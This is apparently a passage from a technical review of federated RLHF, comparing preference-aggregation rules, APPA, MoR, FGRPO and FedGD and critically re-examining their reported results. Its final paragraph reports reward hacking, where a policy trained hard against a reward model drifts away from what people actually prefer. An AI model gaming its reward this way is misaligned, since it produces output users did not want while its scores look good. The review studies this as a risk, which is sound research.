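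Federated training reached 95% of its final loss by round 634, while centralised training took 1,180 epochs. Srewa and colleagues describe this as 46% faster convergence. But each federated round included six local epochs, so by round 634 every group had trained for about 3,800 epochs, over three times as many as the centralised run. The extra training may also explain why the federated predictor's alignment score was about 4% higher. Still, keeping each group's data separate did no visible harm, and scores varied across groups by about the same amount under both methods.

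### The average, the minimum and the rules between them

Let $r_1,\dots,r_N$ be the scores that $N$ groups give to one answer. The server could use their average or their minimum:

$$r_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i, \qquad r_{\min} = \min_i\, r_i$$

Under the average, a gain counts equally whoever receives it. The minimum, which follows the approach of Chakraborty and colleagues, counts only the group that likes the answer least. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, connect the two with a family of rules:

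$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\Big)\quad(\alpha\neq 0), \qquad \mathrm{Agg}_0(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

The server picks $\alpha$ before training and keeps it fixed. The result approaches the minimum as $\alpha$ falls towards minus infinity and the maximum as it rises towards plus infinity.

Suppose three groups score one answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and all three score a second answer 0.6.

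| Rule | First answer | Second answer | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.60 | First |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 0.72 | 0.60 | First |
| Average ($\alpha = 0$) | 0.70 | 0.60 | First |
| $\alpha = -1$ | 0.68 | 0.60 | First |
| $\alpha = -10$ | 0.51 | 0.60 | Second |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.60 | Second |

A small change in a group's score $r_i$ affects the result in proportion to $e^{\alpha r_i}$. For the first answer, the third group has 33% of the influence under the average, 44% at $\alpha = -1$ and 98% at $\alpha = -10$.

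Park and colleagues chose this family because it satisfies several conditions from social choice theory. One of them, the Pigou–Dalton principle, requires that moving reward from a better-off group to a worse-off one never makes the result worse. The principle in its usual form holds only when $\alpha$ is zero or negative. At $\alpha = 1$, for example, the first answer gets 0.72, but it would get only 0.70 if all three groups had scored it 0.7.

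### Weights based on past scores

In December 2025, Srewa and colleagues proposed an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups the model has served badly so far. They developed it into APPA (Adaptive Preference Pluralistic Alignment) in April 2026. The APPA version works as follows.

The server first measures how evenly the groups score each answer, using a fairness index:

$$\mathrm{FI} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{j\in X}\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{CoV}_j^2}, \qquad \mathrm{CoV}_j = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the groups' scores for answer } j}{\text{mean of those scores}}$$

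where $X$ is the current batch of answers. The index is 1 if all groups give identical scores. For scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the mean is 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.216 and the index is 0.913. If the index for the batch is at least 0.99, the server uses the plain average.

Otherwise it uses each group's history $h_g$, a running average of its past scores that starts at zero:

$$h_g^{t} = 0.8\,h_g^{t-1} + 0.2\,\bar r_g^{\,t}$$

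Here $\bar r_g^{\,t}$ is group $g$'s average score for the batch in iteration $t$. A group's weight rises as its history falls:

$$w_g^{t} = \frac{e^{(1-h_g^{t-1})/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{(1-h_k^{t-1})/T}}, \qquad T = 0.1$$

and the combined reward for an answer is

$$R = \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g} e^{\,w_g r_g}\Big)$$

If the three groups' histories are also 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, their weights are 0.7%, 1.8% and 97.6%. APPA then gives the first answer a reward of 0.153 and the second 0.239, so it favours the second, as taking the minimum does.

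A reward of 0.153 looks odd when no group gave the answer less than 0.4. The reason is that the exponents are small. For small $u$, $e^u \approx 1+u$ and $\log(1+u)\approx u$, so

$$R \approx \log\Big(1+\frac{1}{N}\sum_g w_g r_g\Big) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_g w_g r_g$$

The weights add up to 1, so this is the weighted mean divided by the number of groups. In the example, the weighted mean is 0.410, and a third of that is 0.137, close to the exact 0.153. Dividing by $N$ has no effect if the server rescales the rewards in each batch to a standard deviation of 1, as APPA does before each PPO update. But if the server subtracts the KL penalty before rescaling, the penalty counts about $N$ times as much under this rule as under a weighted mean.

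The logarithm and exponentials therefore have little effect, and they slightly favor the best-off group. With equal history weights, that group would have 35.5% of the influence, and the other two would have 34.4% and 30.1%. Only the history weights help the worst-off group. A plain weighted mean would probably do as well, but Srewa and colleagues didn't test one.

Any fixed negative $\alpha$ gives more weight to the groups the model serves badly on each answer, although they write that no single fixed $\alpha$ can do this. At $\alpha = -10$, the influence of the three groups is 0.7%, 1.8% and 97.6%, the same as the weights above. The adaptive rule also uses past scores, so a group that has scored low for many iterations gets extra weight, while a group that dislikes one answer but is usually satisfied does not.

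The weights also differ much less than in the example when groups' histories are close. A group whose history is 0.03 below another's gets only 35% more weight.

### The first comparison of rules

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compares the average, minimum, maximum and adaptive rules on the Pew data, with each country as a client and Gemma-2-2B as the language model. In one task, the model estimates what share of a typical group would choose each answer, and in the other it ranks the answers from most to least popular. PluralLLM predicts each country's answers, and the reward measures how closely the model's output matches those predictions.

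They recommend the adaptive rule for both tasks. For the first, they recommend combining it with a reward based on cosine similarity or on Wasserstein distance (how far one distribution's probability would have to move to match the other). But in this version, the server switched to the plain average whenever the fairness index reached 0.9, and the index on both measures was already 0.97 or 0.98 before reinforcement learning, so the adaptive formula may never have been active. The results are consistent with this. With the cosine reward, for example, the adaptive and average rules have the same average and worst-group scores, to two decimals, on both Wasserstein distance and Kendall's tau (a measure of how well two rankings agree).

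The rules did give different results on the ranking task. When the server used the Borda score as its reward, the results on that measure were:

| Rule | Fairness index | Average score | Worst group's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

This Borda score measures how many answers the model puts in the right position, with the top positions counting most. It is not a Borda count of votes. The adaptive rule had the highest average score, but the average rule was slightly better for the worst-off country. The paper's text reports the opposite for the worst-off country, apparently because it gives the adaptive rule's average scores as its worst-group scores.

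Even the maximum rule, which rewards an answer for pleasing a single country, did about as well for the worst-off country as the other rules. This suggests that the countries' answers were too similar for the choice of rule to matter much. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that this survey may make it relatively easy to satisfy all groups, and propose testing on data where groups disagree more.

### APPA on two surveys and three models

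Srewa and colleagues tested APPA with two more models and added OpinionQA, a survey whose groups are Americans of different religions, incomes, regions and political views. They first fine-tuned each model on the most common answer to every question and then ran PPO under each rule. The tables give the average score across groups and then the worst group's score, both on questions not used in training.

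For estimates of how a group's answers are distributed, the score on the national survey is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The score on the US survey is based on Wasserstein distance because many of that survey's answers have a natural order.

| Survey | Model | Before PPO | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | Gemma-2-2B | 0.786 / 0.779 | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
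| National | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.785 / 0.781 | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| National | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.730 / 0.724 | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| US | Gemma-2-2B | 0.835 / 0.714 | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
| US | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.722 / 0.601 | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |

APPA did best on both measures in every row except Qwen3-0.6B on the US survey, where the minimum rule had a higher average (0.823 against 0.780). Srewa and colleagues attributed this to the model's small size.

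The ranking results, which use the Borda score, are more mixed:

| Survey | Model | Before PPO | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | Gemma-2-2B | 0.339 / 0.329 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| National | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.461 / 0.450 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| National | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.360 / 0.351 | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
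| US | Gemma-2-2B | 0.471 / 0.318 | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| US | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.402 / 0.253 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| US | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.366 / 0.239 | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

The second row shows the problem APPA is meant to solve. Under the average rule, Llama-3.2-3B's average score rose from 0.461 to 0.526, but the worst-off country's score fell from 0.450 to 0.417. APPA raised both the average score and the worst-off country's score.

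On the US survey, APPA never had the best worst-group score, and with Gemma-2-2B the average rule also had a higher average score than APPA. The worst-group scores were all low. A random ranking of four options would score 0.25 on average, so none of the rules helped the worst-off groups much.

According to the abstract, APPA improved worst-group alignment by up to 28% over the average rule. This figure comes from the first row, where the worst-off country's score was 0.461 with APPA and 0.359 with the average rule. But Gemma-2-2B scored 0.434 before any of this training, so APPA's improvement on the original model was 6%. Fine-tuning had cut the score to 0.329 before PPO began. The average rule recovered less than a third of that loss, and most of APPA's lead comes from recovering the rest.

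### Better balance or better training?

The average rule trains the model to maximise the average score, so with enough training no other rule should beat it on that measure, at least on the training questions. Yet APPA had the higher average in all five rows of the first table. This suggests that the average-rule models weren't fully trained, and that APPA's lead comes at least partly from more effective training rather than a better balance between groups.

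The clearest case is Qwen3-0.6B on the national survey, where the average rule left the model slightly worse than before PPO. A rule that only changes the balance between groups shouldn't make the model worse, so this run probably failed for some other reason.

The minimum rule's results are odd too, because in three of the five rows the worst-off group did slightly worse under it than under the average rule, by 0.001 to 0.013. This could happen because the rule raises the lowest score on each question, and different groups can be lowest on different questions. But differences this small could also be chance. The paper gives one figure per setting and no spread over repeated runs, so it's hard to say how much of APPA's lead, about 0.02 in most rows, would remain if the experiments were repeated.

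The fairness index should get even less weight. On the national survey's first task, the average and minimum rules can be compared nine times, across three models and three measures. In eight of those comparisons, the index is lower under the average rule by 0.0300 to 0.0302. Separate training runs would not normally differ by such a constant amount, and the paper doesn't explain why these do.

The fairness index can be misleading even when it is computed correctly. If one group always answers yes and another always answers no, a forecast of 50% yes and 50% no is equally far from both. The index is then exactly 1, although the forecast describes neither group. *Federated Agent Optimization* similarly warns that a single global evaluator may be wrong for every client.

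### Forecasts of opinion, with one vote per group

A typical prompt in these experiments asks the model to estimate how a group would answer a question about Germany's influence in the EU, and a good output is a row of four probabilities. The model can give every opinion some probability, whereas a chatbot explaining vaccines has to write one explanation. Groups may therefore be much harder to reconcile when the model writes ordinary text. Srewa and colleagues name long-form writing as future work.

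The targets are predictions as well. Many countries answered only some of the questions, so PluralLLM fills the gaps, and its predictions serve as the ground truth for both training and testing. If PluralLLM predicts a country's answers wrongly, the language model is rewarded for repeating the error in training, and the test then counts the error as correct. Because all the countries share one predictor, it might also make them look more alike than they are, which would make every rule look fairer. Testing the final models only on questions that a country had answered would avoid both problems.

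Another difficulty is deciding which groups to count and how much weight to give each. Both the average rule and APPA start by treating groups equally, so India counts as much as Australia, although it has over 50 times as many people. In the US survey, the groups overlap. They include men, white people, Protestants, Republicans and people with incomes over $100,000, so someone who belongs to all five counts five times. Weighting by population would give larger groups more say, and dividing people by age instead of religion would change which group is worst off. No aggregation formula can settle these questions, because someone has to choose the groups before the server can apply it. One vote per user might be the obvious choice for the phone company, but the choice is less clear if the clients are hospitals of very different sizes.

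### When clients' scores have different scales

The groups in APPA all compute their scores with the same formula, so a score of 0.8 means the same thing in every group. Scores from clients with their own reward models aren't comparable in this way, because a reward model learns only the differences between answers to the same prompt. Its zero point is therefore arbitrary, and its scale depends on how consistently its users choose.

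Suppose client 1 gives answers X and Y scores of 2 and 1, and client 2 gives them 1 and 2. The average is 1.5 for both answers. If client 2's model scored every answer 10 points lower, its scores would be −9 and −8. The averages would still tie, but both answers' lowest scores would come from client 2, so the minimum rule would choose Y, as client 2 prefers. If client 1's scores were instead ten times as large, at 20 and 10, the average would favor X, as client 1 prefers. Under Park and colleagues' rules, adding the same constant to everyone's scores never changes the choice, but multiplying them all by the same factor can, except under the average, the minimum and the maximum.

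A client could also exploit the rule by under-reporting its scores. In the three-group example, if the first group reported all its scores 0.45 too low, its history would drop from 0.9 to 0.45 and its APPA weight would rise from 0.7% to 37%. Park and colleagues propose charging people a cost calculated to make honest reporting their best strategy, but APPA has no such safeguard.

### MoR: asking one client per answer

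*Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MoR (Mixture-of-Rewards), a method for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Each client trains its own reward model and keeps it. For each question and answer, a small shared network called the router picks the client whose reward model should judge the pair. The server queries only that client, so it doesn't combine scores from different clients.

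To make the scores comparable, each client standardises them before sending them:

$$\bar R_k(x,y) = \frac{R_k(x,y)-\mu_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of client $k$'s scores on its own training data, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero.

The server trains the language model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the model write a group of answers to the same question and rewards those that score above the group's average. Since the router chooses a client separately for each answer, different clients can score answers to the same question. Without standardisation, the model could improve its rewards just by writing answers that are routed to a client that gives higher scores.

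One experiment used Qwen2.5-VL-7B with three clients. The first had questions about diagrams, the second about books, maps and posters, and the third about the positions of objects. The test also included other kinds of questions.

| Source of the reward | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 62.4 |
| Best single client | 60.1 |
| Average of the three clients' scores | 61.1 |
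| One reward model combined with FedAvg | 62.7 |
| Srewa and colleagues' adaptive rule | 48.2 |
| MoR | 70.1 |
| MoR without standardised scores | 54.2 |
| MoR without updating the router during GRPO | 62.8 |

Standardisation added 16 points, even though all three reward models had the same architecture. Most of the other methods made the model worse. But the adaptive rule did slightly better than MoR when the training questions came from outside all the clients' fields. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the rule uses every client.

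In an earlier version of the paper, clients uploaded their reward models and didn't standardise the scores. Its results show how one weak reward model can lower the score from averaging. On detailed image descriptions, Lu and colleagues got an average judge's score of 4.97 by averaging three different reward models, compared with 7.73 by routing. One of the three models scored only 3.44 on its own. On text-reading tasks, averaging did just as well as routing, scoring 8.76 compared with 8.73.

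These experiments test domain differences. In the experiment with three clients, the preferred answer is the correct option in a multiple-choice question, so clients given the same question would agree. Each client trains the router to recognise that client's own data, so the router learns which field a question comes from. Lu and colleagues introduce the problem with a different case, in which one client wants a detailed description of a photo of a road and another wants only the hazards. The router's only inputs are the photo, the question and the answer, so it can't tell which client's user is asking. It would pick one of the two judges on other grounds, and that client's preference would prevail.

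### What standardising removes

Standardised scores share a unit, but they no longer show how much is at stake for each client. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FGRPO*, explain the problem for a design in which each client trains the model itself with GRPO and the server combines the results. GRPO turns the scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$ of $K$ answers to the same question into advantages:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

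Suppose one client's three answers score 0.90, 0.90 and 0.93, and another client's score 0, 0 and 1. The advantages are −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41 in both cases, so an improvement from 0.90 to 0.93 gets the same weight in the update as an improvement from 0 to 1. When the server averages the clients' updates, trivial gains at one client can interfere with large ones at another.

MoR standardises scores over a client's whole training set, which keeps the difference between an easy question and a hard one at the same client. Scores from different clients still aren't comparable. A score of 1 means one standard deviation better than that client's usual answer, which could be a small improvement for one client and a large one for another. If one phone user barely cares whether answers contain jokes and another can't stand them, standardising could give their views equal force. That might be fair,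 on the principle that everyone gets the same say, but it discards the strength of preference that an average is supposed to reflect.

Chen and colleagues address this by comparing each client's reward with its own past rewards. The server keeps a running average of each client's reward, measures how far the latest reward is above it, and divides that difference by how much the client's reward usually fluctuates. Clients with larger relative gains get more weight. In tests with five clients on mathematical reasoning and geometry tasks, FGRPO had the highest total accuracy with all four models on both datasets, beating the best alternative by 0.7 to 3.0 percentage points. Some of the smaller leads are within the variation between runs.

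All of these tasks have a correct answer, so a client's progress is a reasonable sign that its update is useful to others. When clients' preferences conflict, the same weighting could be harmful. If two clients want opposite answers and the shared model starts to move towards one of them, that client's reward rises and the server gives it more weight, which moves the model further in the same direction. APPA would instead give more weight to the client that was losing.

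## FedGD: a shared reward model that starts at chance

A server produces a single model however it combines the clients' scores, so that model can't satisfy all the clients when some want opposite answers. Kim and colleagues use the shared model only as a starting point. Clients first train a reward model together with FedAvg. Each client then trains its own copy for a few more steps on its own choices and keeps the result. This is the most direct test so far of whether conflicting preferences make a shared model useless to every client.

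The clients are the 40 simulated users with fixed tastes in style, who form four groups:

| Group | Preferred level | Preferred tone |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Elementary | Humorous |
| G2 | Elementary | Serious |
| G3 | PhD | Humorous |
| G4 | PhD | Serious |

Each client sets aside 50 of its 1,300 preference pairs for validation and 50 for testing. The reward model is Qwen2-0.5B with a LoRA adapter. In each round, the server picks five clients, and each takes 30 training steps with 16 pairs per step.

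FedGD's code comes from FedBiscuit, so the reward model reads both answers together and outputs one number for each. The difference between the two numbers is the reward margin $m$, and the loss is the usual $-\log\sigma(m)$.

### From 50% to 93% in ten steps

Kim and colleagues compared FedAvg with two kinds of central training that used the same number of updates. One trained a single model on everyone's pooled data. The other trained a separate model for each true group, which a real server couldn't do because it wouldn't know the groups. With ten clients in each group and 200 rounds of training, the models predicted this share of the clients' choices:

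| Starting model | Before local training (%) | After ten local steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One model, pooled data | 50.45 | 52.15 |
| Separate model for each true group | 92.20 | 91.45 |
| One model, FedAvg | 50.40 | 93.45 |

Ten steps use at most 160 preference pairs, which a phone user with a few hundred choices could supply. Clients that began with the untuned Qwen2-0.5B were still at 49.95% after ten steps and had reached only 58.05% after 80, so the shared model had gained something useful from FedAvg that its initial accuracy didn't show.

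That initial accuracy gives very little information, because any model that can't distinguish between opposite groups of equal size will average about 50% across them. The FedAvg model scored about 80% for G3 and 20% for G2, which has the opposite tastes, so it leaned towards humorous, PhD-level answers.

### Keeping the feature and cancelling the sign

To predict a client's choice, a reward model has to detect which answer is elementary and which is PhD-level, and encode which level the client prefers. Kim and colleagues argue that averaging strengthens the detector because all clients need the same one. The clients differ only in the sign of the preference, so averaging cancels their updates to it.

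A two-parameter model shows how this can work. Let $b$ be the strength of the detector and $w$ the preferred side, so the margin for the elementary answer is $m = wb$. Training starts at $b = 1$ and $w = 0$, with a step size of 0.5.

For a client who prefers elementary answers, the first step raises $w$ to 0.25. $b$ stays unchanged because it has no effect on the margin while $w$ is zero. The second step raises $w$ to 0.47 and $b$ to 1.055. For a client who prefers PhD-level answers, $w$ falls to −0.47, but $b$ again rises to 1.055, because a stronger detector also makes a negative margin more negative. The server averages the two results to get $w = 0$ and $b = 1.055$. After many such rounds, $b$ is large and $w$ is still zero.

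A client can adapt this model quickly. One local step from $w = 0$ produces a margin of $0.25b^2$, which is 0.25 when $b = 1$ and 2.25 when $b = 3$.

If each client took only one step per round, $b$ would never grow. In *FedAvg with Fine Tuning*, Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2022) prove a similar result for linear regression, where every client's answers depend on the same few features but with different weights. FedAvg with at least two local steps per round learns the shared features if the clients' weights vary enough, but training with one step per round can fail to learn them however long it runs. In their simulation, one-step training reached a stationary point of the average loss and FedAvg did not, yet a new client got better results by fine-tuning the FedAvg model. The gradient of the average loss, which Jiang's analysis of FedDPO bounds, is therefore a poor guide to how well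 clients can adapt a model.

The proof doesn't cover language models, but one of the experiments by Kim and colleagues is consistent with its result. As they increased the number of local steps per round from 1 to 30, FedAvg's accuracy after adaptation rose. This trend mostly disappeared with a learning rate a tenth as large, so the clients' models apparently have to move some distance from the server's model before averaging helps.

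Researchers had seen a similar effect in handwriting recognition. Jiang, Konečný and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Federated Learning Personalization via Model Agnostic Meta Learning*, found that FedAvg models were easier to adapt to a new writer than centrally trained models with similar initial accuracy. They also found a trade-off. Further training with one local step per round raised a FedAvg model's initial accuracy from 74.4% to 83.2% but lowered its accuracy after adaptation from 88.4% to 87.6%. They point out that initial accuracy still matters, because some clients have no data to adapt with. In the preference experiment, such a client would be left with a model that predicts its choices no better than chance, on average. (*One Adapts to Any* (2026) applies the same idea without federation, training shared starting weights for a reward model that can adapt to a user in one or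 a few steps.)

### Margins and flatness

Two measurements support the account by Kim and colleagues. One is the average reward margin before adaptation, separately for test pairs that the model got right and wrong. The other is the gradient quotient, which measures how much a client's gradient changes after one training step:

$$\mathrm{GQ} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\frac{g_j(\theta-\eta\, g(\theta))}{g_j(\theta)}-1\right|$$

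Here $g_j$ is the gradient for parameter $j$, $n$ is the number of trainable parameters in a layer and $\eta$ is the step size. If a gradient entry goes from 0.40 to 0.36, it contributes 0.1. A low quotient means that the loss is fairly flat around the model and that successive steps move the model in the same direction. The table gives the average over layers and clients.

| Starting model (equal groups) | Gradient quotient | Margin when right | Margin when wrong | Wrong pairs corrected in ten steps (%) |
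|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, pooled data | 1.14 | 16.00 | −15.77 | 21 |
| Separate model for each true group | 0.86 | 22.88 | −12.39 | 26 |
| One model, FedAvg | 0.10 | 2.38 | −2.34 | 92 |

The FedAvg model had small margins, so a few steps corrected most of its mistakes. It also kept 94% of its correct predictions.

Kim and colleagues' explanation for the flatness, that the margins are small, is less convincing. The curvature of $-\log\sigma(m)$ is $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, which is largest at zero. It is 0.25 at a margin of 0, about 0.08 at −2.34 and almost zero at −16. Any extra flatness must come from how the network's outputs depend on its parameters. The simpler explanation is that training has to raise a margin of −2.34 much less than one of −16.

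The pooled model is also a weak baseline. With equal groups, the pooled loss is lowest at a margin of zero, where it equals 0.69. The model instead produces margins of about 16 in both directions, and half of them are wrong, which gives a test loss of nearly 8. It had probably memorised individual training choices, and a lower learning rate or earlier stopping might have produced a much better starting point.

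The separate group models are a stronger baseline, but FedAvg's lead over them after ten steps was only two points, or 40 of the 2,000 test pairs. When Kim and colleagues trained everything for 400 rounds, the lead after ten steps shrank to 0.3 points, but after 80 steps it was 3.1 points. They conclude that clients don't need a starting model for their own group. However, the group models were trained centrally, so the comparison varies both the grouping and the training method. Running FedAvg inside each true group would have isolated the effect of grouping.

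FedBiscuit, the other test of grouping, reached only 66.90% after ten steps. This may be due more to its slow update rule than to grouping, since each selector here moves only about 3% of the way towards its clients' adapters in an average round.

### When the groups are unequal

With 15 clients in each of G1 and G2 and five in each of G3 and G4, the shared model adapted much worse. After 200 rounds, FedAvg's accuracy was 61.80% before local training and 61.75% after ten steps. Initial accuracy again varied widely between groups, from about 10% for G4 to 98% for G1, so the model did work well for the 15 clients who liked elementary, humorous answers.

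These numbers are close to what a model would score by always choosing the elementary answer and the humorous one. That model would be right for 30 of the 40 clients on level and 20 on tone, which averages 62.5%.

The model's margin averaged −27.02 on the pairs it got wrong. The first local step moved the margin in the right direction for 97% of these pairs, but ten steps corrected only 2% of them.

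Kim and colleagues blame the imbalance, because the signs no longer cancel when one side has three times as many clients. This explains the preference for elementary answers but not the preference for humour, since 20 clients wanted humour and 20 didn't. Random sampling may be responsible for that one. The server picks five clients per round, an odd number, so one side always has a majority, and several rounds in a row that favour the same side can shift the model substantially.

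To test their explanation, they changed only how the server picked clients. Each round now included one client from every group and a fifth client chosen at random. Accuracy before local training fell to 54.95%, but after ten steps it was 92.35%, with every group above 90%.

### How FedGD finds the groups

That test relied on knowing the true groups. FedGD (federated learning with group debiasing) estimates them during the first half of training and uses them for balanced sampling in the second half:

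1. The server creates several reward models, called experts, and assigns each client to one at random. The main experiments use four.
2. In each round, the server picks clients so that every current group has an equal chance of being heard. Each client trains its group's expert, and the server moves the expert 60% of the way towards the average of all the copies that the group has returned since the last regrouping.
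3. The server also keeps a reference model, the plain average of all the copies returned in the latest round.
4. Every 20 rounds, each client joins the expert with the lowest loss on its validation pairs, as in FedBiscuit. The server then resets every expert to the reference model, so that no expert carries over what it learned from former members.
5. Halfway through training, the clients choose once more, and the server fixes the groups and discards the experts.
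6. The server trains one new reward model from scratch with balanced sampling. It averages the adapters within each group by the amount of data, then gives every group equal weight.
7. Each client takes the finished model and trains it further on its own pairs.

The random groups in step 1 contain slightly different mixes of clients, so the experts start to differ. Clients then move to the expert that suits them best, which makes the groups more distinct. With unequal groups, the assignments settled by about round 100 and matched the four true groups exactly, so FedGD also reached 92.35%.

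Starting the final model from scratch gave higher accuracy than continuing from the reference model. After ten steps, Kim and colleagues measured 92.35% from scratch against 91.00% from the reference model with unequal groups, and 94.55% against 87.95% with equal groups. They think the reference model still carries biases from the early rounds, when the groups were unreliable.

FedGD also worked with fewer experts, scoring 91.00% with two and 92.80% with three. With two experts, it separated the clients who wanted elementary answers from those who wanted PhD-level ones. This test was fairly easy, however, because level was the only unbalanced preference. If tone had been unbalanced too, two groups might not have been enough.

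Finding the groups adds 1,600 adapter downloads to the 2,000 of ordinary training, because all 40 clients download four experts at each of ten regroupings. A phone company would struggle to have every user online for each regrouping, though it could probably regroup a sample of users. A client in a group of five takes part in training three times as often as one in a group of 15, so users with unusual tastes use more battery and send more updates. Grouping also reveals to the server which clients have similar preferences, as in FedBiscuit.

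### What more training does

FedGD's 92.35% took 400 rounds, 200 to find the groups and 200 to train the final model. The fair comparison is therefore with 400 rounds of plain FedAvg:

| Method, unequal groups | Before local training (%) | After ten steps (%) | After 80 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, 400 rounds | 55.60 | 90.55 | 93.80 |
| FedGD, 400 rounds in total | 54.95 | 92.35 | 93.75 |

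Doubling the training removed nearly all of FedAvg's disadvantage. FedGD still led by 1.8 points after ten steps, but the lead was gone after 80. Kim and colleagues conclude that imbalance slows learning without preventing it, and that FedGD's benefit is faster adaptation. A client that can run 80 steps could use plain FedAvg and avoid the regrouping.

It's less clear why the extra rounds helped. The detector may have improved, which should let clients adapt in fewer steps. But FedAvg's accuracy before local training also fell from 61.80% to 55.60%, so the model had become less one-sided, even though three-quarters of the clients still preferred elementary answers. If the model swings back and forth as different clients take part, the result could depend on when training stops. Running several random seeds and measuring accuracy every 20 rounds or so would settle this, but the available results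 cover only two stopping points and one seed.

The simulated tastes are also very simple, so it isn't surprising that 160 pairs are enough. A real person's taste in answers has more dimensions, and a single choice reveals less about it.

### Real annotators

Kim and colleagues also tested FedGD on the Reddit TL;DR comparisons, using 34 of the paid workers as clients. These workers had made 144,502 comparisons in total. Nobody knows what preference groups, if any, they form. Each figure below shows accuracy before local training and after 240 local steps. "Gemma-2B" here is the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2.

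| Starting model | Qwen2-0.5B (%) | Qwen2.5-1.5B (%) | Gemma-2B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model, client trains alone | 51.24 → 54.59 | 49.59 → 61.12 | 58.53 → 67.71 |
| One model, pooled data | 58.06 → 61.00 | 63.71 → 64.53 | 64.65 → 66.41 |
| One model, FedAvg | 60.82 → 63.00 | 67.88 → 68.53 | 71.29 → 71.47 |
| FedGD | 60.59 → 64.41 | 68.65 → 70.29 | 70.29 → 72.35 |

These results differ from the simulation's. With Gemma-2B, the shared FedAvg model scored 71.29% before any adaptation, compared with 67.71% for clients that trained alone. Personalising this ordinary FedAvg model through local training added only 0.18 points, or three of the 1,700 test pairs. One shared model therefore served these workers reasonably well.

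Some of the shared model's lead over clients training alone may come from extra training, though. Those clients trained for 240 steps, which covered 3,840 examples, less than one pass over the average worker's data. In the federated run, the average worker had already contributed about 1,760 local steps before adaptation began.

FedGD had the best final score with all three base models. Its leads over FedAvg were 1.4, 1.8 and 0.9 points, or 24, 30 and 15 test pairs. An accuracy near 70% on 1,700 pairs has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and all the results come from a single seed. The consistent lead is mildly encouraging, but the three experiments share the same workers, so they aren't independent tests.

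The spread across workers isn't very informative either. With Gemma-2B, the standard deviation of the workers' accuracies was about seven points for both methods. With only 50 test pairs per worker, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about six points, even if the model were equally accurate for every worker. So we can't tell from these results whether FedGD helped workers with unusual preferences, which is its purpose.

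FedGD's lead could also come from its weighting, which is unrelated to preferences. FedAvg gives more weight to workers with more data, while FedGD weights every group equally, which may reduce the influence of the busiest workers. Running FedGD with random groups would show how much the discovered groups contribute.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives some idea of the room for improvement. Its labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time on the training comparisons. At that rate, a perfect model that didn't know who was choosing could score between 72% and 83%. The low end applies if people are evenly split on some pairs and unanimous on the rest, and the high end if a small minority of the same size disagrees on every pair. The shared Gemma-2B model scored just below this range, so improving the shared model might still raise accuracy more than personalisation would.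 In the same paper, doubling the size of the reward model raised its accuracy by about 1.8 points, as much as FedGD's largest lead over FedAvg.

### Predicting a choice is not writing an answer

All of these figures measure how often a reward model predicts a client's choice between two existing answers. Kim and colleagues didn't use their personalised reward models to train a language model, so it's unknown whether any client would get better text.

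A more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee better output from the language model it guides. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested reward models on pairs in which both answers were good but only one met a particular user's needs. They then used six of the models to improve a small language model's output, and compared the models' ranking by accuracy with their ranking by how good the resulting output was. The rank correlation was 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers and 0.37 when it guided PPO training, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Ma and colleagues present this as a strong relationship, and it was stronger than for two earlier benchmarks. But with only six models, unrelated rankings would often correlate this well by chance.

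Reward hacking is another risk. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, light training against an early reward model improved the summaries, but much heavier training made them worse, and the reward model's predictions eventually ran opposite to people's preferences. A reward model that a client has adapted with 160 choices may be even easier to exploit.

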